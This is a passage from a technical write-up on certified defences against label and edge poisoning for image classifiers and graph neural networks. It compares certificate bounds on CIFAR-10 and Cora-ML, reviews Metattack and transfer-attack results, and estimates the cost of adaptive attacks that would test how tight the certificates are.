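*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaced this assumption with a count of how many labels the attacker must change in each part to move its vote. If every vote in the example took four changes to move, the attacker would need 60 changes to move 15 votes, and the certified size would be 59 instead of 14. In general, the attacker's best strategy is to start with the votes that take the fewest changes to move, and to change only as many labels in each part as needed to move its vote.

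The difference was large for image classifiers with few parts. On CIFAR-10 with ten parts, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels, while the ordinary bound can't exceed five. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173, and the two methods give the same answer because one changed label is often enough to change a vote. These results are for infinitely wide networks classifying images, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues expect a similar pattern on graphs.

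Certified accuracy is also pessimistic because Levine and Feizi let the attacker spend the whole budget separately on each test item. Metattack has to lower accuracy over the whole graph with a single set of edge changes, so it will usually do less damage than the certificate allows for.

Attacks beyond the certified size have done little harm so far, but the two tests below are weak evidence because the second uses a transfer attack and the first appears to as well. Li, Pang and colleagues ran Metattack against the node-centric version of PGNNCert on Cora-ML, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% after 40 changes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that edges Meta-PGD had chosen for an ordinary GCN hardly affected ST-GPA with 800 parts.

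An adaptive attack may be easier than Gosch, Chen and colleagues suggest. They regard it as an open problem because the attacker would have to differentiate through the partition and the training of many classifiers. But the hash function is fixed and the parts don't affect one another, so an attacker could work on each part separately and then combine the smallest effective changes.

The attacker could even search for single edges without using gradients. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, or roughly 4,900 per part. Training one part takes 1.9 seconds when the defender adds as many synthetic edges as the original graph has. Trying every pair in every part would therefore take about 87 days on one graphics card, and trying a random 5% of them would take about four days. The full search would show exactly which votes a single edge can change, and so how often the certificate's main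 assumption is true.
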